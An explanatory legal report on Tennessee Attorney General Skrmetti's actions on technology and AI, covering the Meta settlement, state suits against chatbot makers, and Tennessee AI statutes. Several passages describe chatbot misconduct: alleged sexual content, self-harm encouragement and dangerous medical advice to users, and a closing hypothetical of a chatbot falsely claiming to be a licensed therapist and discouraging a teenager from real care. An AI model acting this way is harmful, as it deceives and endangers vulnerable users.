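Skrmetti's biggest success against a technology company also depended on what the company knew. Tennessee and Colorado coordinated the states' case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram, and Tennessee led the investigation, according to NewsChannel 5. The states alleged that Meta had built features that led minors to use its platforms compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. Skrmetti said "a lot of documents" showed Meta knew its product was harming children's mental health, and contrasted them with the company's public statements.

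Tennessee had its own lawsuit against Meta in a state court in Nashville. On 13 April 2026, the Tennessee Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in that case, according to the court's *Discretionary Appeals Grants & Denials List* (2026). In August, a group of other states went to trial against Meta in a federal court in Oakland, California. Meta and the states announced a settlement on 26 August, during the trial's second week.

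Meta, which denied any liability, agreed to pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. The last $5 billion depends on other large social media companies adopting comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Axios' *Tennessee will get $751.9 million from Meta settlement* (2026) reported that the state's share will go to a new Children's Digital Protection Fund. The $751.9 million probably includes some of the conditional money, so the guaranteed amount is likely lower.

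Among other changes, Meta must

- limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram;
- block them from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. by default;
- hide the number of likes from them unless a parent decides otherwise;
- offer them a chronological feed that isn't personalised;
- get better at detecting children under 13 and teenagers who pose as adults.

None of these terms governs what Meta's chatbots may say to a child, even though Meta's chatbot guidelines had provoked the August 2025 letter. According to PPC Land (2026), the agreement mentions AI chatbots only to exclude them from the new rivals that would count as social media platforms. Time teenagers spend messaging doesn't count towards the two-hour limit. If Meta treats a conversation with a chatbot as messaging, a teenager could perhaps continue it after reaching the limit.

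The states can probably still sue Meta over its chatbots. They gave up claims arising from the conduct they had alleged, mainly addictive features, misleading statements and the collection of young children's data. But they kept the right to pursue certain investigations of Meta that Colorado's attorney general had listed in a separate letter. On the day of the settlement, he said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026).

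*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports complaints that Meta is paying too little for a company of its size and that stricter age checks threaten privacy. Others object that the First Amendment would have prevented legislatures from imposing some of the same changes. This objection matters for future chatbot cases because attorneys general could use the threat of enormous penalties to obtain rules that a court might have struck down in a statute. Meta did consent to the terms, but it had strong reasons to do so when facing a claim for roughly $200 billion.

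The settlement is also somewhat at odds with Skrmetti's view that policymakers should hold companies responsible for harm without prescribing how they build their products. It even regulates how many times a day a user may attempt an age check. He might answer that Meta could have chosen its own safeguards first. He now wants "the rest of Big Tech" to "catch up to Meta".

### Suits against chatbot makers

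Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants.

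Kentucky accuses the company of exposing children to sexual content, violence and encouragement to harm themselves, and of misleading parents about the risks. It wants civil penalties, the surrender of profits and a court order changing the company's practices, according to State AG Report. Kentucky also brought privacy claims, including an allegation that the company repurposed users' data to fine-tune its language model, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Kentucky could win on these claims even if a court decides that the conversations themselves are protected speech.

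Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Those states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The accusation closely resembles the one in Skrmetti's case against Roblox, but the states also object to what ChatGPT told people, including dangerous medical advice.

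Tennessee does not appear to have sued any chatbot maker. It came closest in October 2026, after Character Technologies had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganises or sells its business under a court's supervision. Skrmetti and the attorneys general of 38 other states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. States use such a notice to tell the court that they have an interest in the case and are not giving up any of their rights.

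A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments that are enforcing their regulatory powers, which generally include consumer protection. A state can usually still sue, seek an injunction and have a court decide how much the company owes in penalties. But it must normally wait with the other creditors to collect the money, and there may be little left.

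The states were right to worry about what would happen to Character.AI's business. The company holds private conversations from millions of users, including children, and some of them disclose mental-health problems. A bankruptcy court can often let a buyer take a company's assets free of old claims against the seller. According to the Tennessee Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general wanted the court to deal with the company's safety and privacy problems before any sale. Skrmetti said that AI companies "cannot use bankruptcy as an end run around their responsibilities".

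Skrmetti has not said why Tennessee left the first chatbot lawsuits to other states. He may be investigating companies privately, and he may also have been short of staff. He told Steptoe that handling one large case entirely in-house would have taken nearly all his consumer-protection resources, and that he could hardly have brought the Roblox case without an outside law firm. Kentucky also hired a private firm with a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation for its case against Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Skrmetti is wary of the big plaintiffs' firms in multistate cases because he thinks those that care only about money make it harder for states to win protections for their citizens.

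## Tennessee's AI statutes and the attorney general's part in them

Skrmetti has lobbied Congress hard not to preempt state AI laws, but he does not appear to have gone to court to defend or enforce any Tennessee statute aimed at AI. Nobody seems to have challenged one, and most of them leave enforcement to private plaintiffs or local prosecutors. His work in court has involved more general laws and a statute on social media.

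### The ELVIS Act

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect on 1 July 2024. It amended a 1984 statute that the legislature had passed largely to protect Elvis Presley's estate, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The old law covered names, photographs and likenesses. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) added voices, including simulated ones that listeners can readily identify. Every individual, famous or not, now has a property right in all four, and can sue anyone who

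- knowingly uses them in advertising or fundraising without consent;
- makes the person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it;
- knowingly distributes an unauthorised tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness.

Both the artist and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue. The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news reports, criticism and parody.

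The rule on tools would clearly apply to someone who sold a program for imitating one country star. But a general voice-cloning service could argue that the rule doesn't cover it because its main purpose isn't to imitate any particular person, even if some customers use it that way.

The act gives the attorney general no role. Chambers notes that a violation is also a Class A misdemeanour, but local district attorneys normally prosecute those. Skrmetti could use the TCPA if a cloned voice deceived consumers, for example by making a singer seem to have endorsed a product.

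Skrmetti's main contribution to the ELVIS Act has therefore been his campaign against the moratorium, though part of the act might have survived anyway. The act never mentions AI, and its protection of voices would apply to a human impressionist too, so Tennessee could have argued that it was a generally applicable law. The moratorium would mostly have exempted such laws. That argument would have been weaker for the act's rule on tools, which regulates algorithms directly.

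### Child sexual abuse material and deepfakes

In 2023 Skrmetti joined other attorneys general in asking Congress to extend existing bans on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Tennessee made that change to its own criminal code the next year, when the General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 911* added images "created, adapted, or modified by artificial intelligence" to the material that the state's child-exploitation offences cover.

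The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 741* makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed to create sexual material involving minors. The bill made possession a Class E felony, distribution a Class C felony and production a Class B felony, the most serious of the three. It became Public Chapter 257 in April 2025, according to FastDemocracy (2025).

The law lets prosecutors bring a charge without finding an illegal image. They could charge someone who had adapted a model to make such images but not yet used it. The law probably doesn't cover a general image generator that a user abuses, since nobody designed it to make illegal images. The factors a court must consider in deciding what a tool is for include what the defendant said about it, how the seller advertised it and whether it has legitimate uses.

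Here too, local district attorneys bring the cases, and Skrmetti's office would normally become involved only if a defendant appealed. In 2025 the legislature also passed a Preventing Deepfake Images Act, which relies on victims and prosecutors to enforce it. Victims of sexual deepfakes can claim their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, according to Chambers, and disclosing such images is a crime in some cases.

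### SB 1580 and chatbots as therapists

Skrmetti has a more direct role under Senate Bill 1580, which Governor Lee signed on 1 April 2026 and which took effect on 1 July. No one who develops or deploys an AI system may "advertise or represent to the public" that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). State law already defined that term to include certain licensed psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, and marital and family therapists.

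A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the TCPA and carries a civil penalty of $5,000, according to Healthcare Law Insights (2026), a legal blog. Skrmetti can therefore use his ordinary consumer-protection powers, and private individuals can also sue. He does not appear to have announced any case under the law.

SB 1580 regulates what companies claim about AI, and does not stop a chatbot from discussing depression or suggesting ways to cope with it. This should make the law easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. The law is also easy for companies to follow, but it does little about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without claiming any qualification.

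### The CHAT Act became a study

Senate Bill 1700, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act, orders a study and does not regulate chatbots, though online summaries disagree about this. Senator Raumesh Akbari, a Democrat, introduced it with detailed rules, but the Senate replaced all of them with the study. That version became Public Chapter 1082 in May 2026. The State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026) lists it as a study.

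The confusion is understandable, because LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026) marks the bill as enacted and prints the original rules at length before the amendments. BillTrack50's *TN SB1700* (2026) correctly describes a study but still calls it the CHAT Act.

As introduced, the *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act* would have greatly expanded Skrmetti's powers. It would have prohibited operators from offering minors any companion chatbot "capable of" encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations or urging a child to keep secrets, among other things. Chatbots would have had to remind users every 30 minutes that they were not human. Companies would have had to report to the attorney general every three months on how often their chatbots gave out information about suicide, self-harm or illegal activity. He could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, 25 times the ordinary TCPA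 maximum. Parents could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

The words "capable of" were a serious weakness. Users can sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards, so a strict court might have found almost any companion chatbot capable of something on the list. To be sure of complying, a company would have had to exclude minors altogether.

The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, will conduct the study. The Senate first gave it until January 2027, then removed the deadline. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) schedules the final report for January 2028.

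Another 2026 bill, SB 1493, also became a study. It would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or cause certain other harms. The House version also covered training an AI to simulate a person's appearance, voice or mannerisms, and made violations a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, according to Healthcare Law Insights. TACIR plans to finish that study by January 2027. It intends to interview the attorney general's office for both studies, so Skrmetti will have a chance to influence what the legislature does next.

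### The safety-plan bill and the White House

House Bill 1898 and its Senate companion, SB 2171, came closer to regulating the largest AI companies. They would have required developers of advanced models to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children. Companies would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general. These reports would have helped Skrmetti, whose strongest cases depend on showing what a company knew.

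The sponsors narrowed the bill after the White House reviewed it, according to Andrew Doris, an analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project. He told a state advisory council that the bill incorporated the White House's feedback, as StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reported. It isn't clear which amendments the White House asked for. Together, they

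- limited the rules for advanced models to developers with more than $500 million in revenue;
- limited the chatbot rules to services with $25 million in annual revenue and at least a million monthly users;
- excluded certain chatbots, such as those in video games and customer service;
- defined "catastrophic risk" more narrowly;
- asked companies to publish summaries of their safety practices and not full internal documents.

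Some amendments went the other way and strengthened the protections for minors.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, still opposed the bill. In its testimony, NetChoice (2026) argued that forcing a company to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk would violate the First Amendment, because the explanation is a judgment, not a plain fact. It also warned that the Justice Department might sue Tennessee, because Trump's December 2025 executive order targeted laws of this kind. NetChoice thought the order's child safety exemption was too narrow to cover the rules on catastrophic risk.

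The free-speech objection is serious, and publishing a summary would not entirely remove it. The warning about a federal lawsuit is less convincing if the White House had reviewed the bill and its comments had shaped the text, although a review doesn't bind the Justice Department. NetChoice also described a Nashville health startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding that would have to hire outside auditors, but the revenue thresholds StateScoop reported would have exempted such a company.

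The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, called the bill's idea of catastrophic risk outdated and too broad. In *HB 1898* (2026), it also objected that the bill would impose design requirements on general-purpose models, when many companies add child protections later, in the finished product. Doris maintained that the bill set no rules for how companies build models. StateScoop's description of the bill supports him, since it is mostly about publishing plans.

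The two also disagreed about what would happen if Congress acted. CCIA said that a federal AI framework would void the state law but could take years to arrive. Doris described a more limited provision allowing state officials to accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting standard.

The House passed the bill 94–0 on 16 April 2026, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate had sent its version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee the day before. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate version as dead from 24 April.

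Skrmetti does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. He says his office doesn't make policy, so he may have thought the bill was the legislature's business. That can't be the whole explanation, because he openly campaigns for and against bills in Congress.

### NetChoice's challenge to the social-media law

The closest thing to a court test of Tennessee's AI statutes is NetChoice's lawsuit against a different law, the Protecting Children from Social Media Act. Since January 2025, that act has required social media companies to verify new users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account, and give parents tools to supervise the account. It covers services where users publish posts for one another, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time.

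NetChoice sued in October 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Skrmetti from enforcing the act while the case continues. It argues that people shouldn't have to give up private information to read or speak online, and that research on social media's harms mostly shows correlation. Skrmetti replied that the law "does not control what anyone can say or not say online" (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025). His solicitor general, Matt Rice, told the appeals court that the law "imposes a minimal burden" (Tennessee Attorney General, *Statement on Today’s NetChoice v. Skrmetti Oral Arguments*, 2026).

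In June 2025 the district court sided with Skrmetti and refused the injunction because NetChoice had not shown that its members faced irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory couldn't repair. In August 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed by two votes to one. *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026) held that money spent on complying with a law can be irreparable harm if companies can't recover it after winning. The threat of enforcement can also deter speech before enforcement begins, and the judges cited Skrmetti's statements during the case as evidence that the threat was real.

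The appeals court sent the case back to the district court, which must now consider whether NetChoice is likely to win its constitutional challenge and weigh the other interests involved. The appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as NetChoice acknowledged. It also did not grant an injunction, so Skrmetti remained free to enforce the law.

He has some reason for optimism. In June 2026 a divided panel of the same appeals court upheld Ohio's law requiring parental consent for children under 16, according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. But MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reported that Ohio still could not enforce the law in mid-August.

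The August ruling would also help an AI company that wanted to block a Tennessee AI statute. If the statute were expensive to obey, as the safety-plan bill might have been, the company could show irreparable harm fairly easily, though it would still have to persuade the judge on the other points. SB 1580 is less vulnerable because a company can comply by not calling its product a therapist.

### Rent-setting software

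Skrmetti's most important case about algorithms doesn't depend on an AI statute. In August 2024, Tennessee, seven other states and the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and vacancies, and that its algorithm used the pooled data to recommend rents to each of them. LivCor, a landlord the plaintiffs later added to the case, settled for $7 million in June 2026.

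Skrmetti argues that competitors may not use software to do what they may not do in person. Landlords who met every week to swap confidential figures and discuss rents would risk an antitrust suit, and he sees no reason to treat them differently because a program handles the exchange.

Antitrust law generally punishes agreements, but two landlords who buy the same software haven't necessarily made one. RealPage says its customers are free to reject its recommendations. The states' case is strongest if landlords knew that their rivals were also supplying data and expected everyone to follow the advice. A settlement leaves undecided whether the landlords had an agreement.

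The moratorium applied only to state and local laws, so it would not have stopped a state from suing under federal antitrust law. It would have been a much bigger obstacle to a new Tennessee law against rent-setting algorithms.

Another general statute, the Tennessee Information Protection Act, has applied since July 2025 to large companies that handle many residents' data. It requires them to get consent before processing sensitive information, including health data. They must also assess the risks of certain kinds of profiling, and the attorney general can ask to see the assessments, according to Chambers. He could learn a lot about an AI product from them without first accusing its maker of wrongdoing.

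### A chatbot that claims to be a therapist

Suppose a 15-year-old in Memphis has been telling a companion chatbot about her depression. She asks whether it is a real therapist, and it replies that it is licensed in Tennessee. Her parents pay $10 a month for the service.

If this happened in June 2026, Skrmetti could sue the company under the TCPA for deceiving a consumer about what its product was. He would not need to show that the family lost money. The ordinary penalty would be at most $1,000 per violation, with up to $10,000 more if the company had knowingly targeted minors. The parents could recover damages only for a financial loss, which might be just a few months' subscription.

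If it happened in August 2026, SB 1580 might also apply. Skrmetti could then seek $5,000 per violation without proving that the company had targeted minors. If the chatbot had given the same answer in 1,000 conversations and a court counted each as a violation, the total would be $5 million, compared with a $1 million ceiling under the ordinary TCPA penalty. The parents could also sue under the new law, but because their right to sue comes through the TCPA, a court might still require them to prove a financial loss.

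The company's best defence would be that it never represented anything "to the public". SB 1580 regulates the people who develop or deploy an AI system, and here the false claim came from the system itself, in a private conversation. Skrmetti could reply that the company offered the chatbot to everyone in Tennessee and is responsible for what the chatbot tells them. He would have a much easier case if the company had listed the character as "Licensed Therapist" in its app. If he lost this argument, he could still rely on the TCPA's general ban on deception, which isn't limited to public statements.

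If the moratorium had passed, Tennessee probably could not have enforced SB 1580, which applies only to AI, but the older claim would probably have survived because it rests on a general law.

Suppose the chatbot says it isn't a therapist, but keeps counselling the girl every night and discourages her from seeing a real one. SB 1580 wouldn't apply, so Skrmetti would have to argue that the company's conduct was unfair, or find something misleading in its advertising. The original CHAT Act would have covered this directly, because it prohibited companion chatbots that could offer minors unsupervised therapy or discourage them from seeking professional help.
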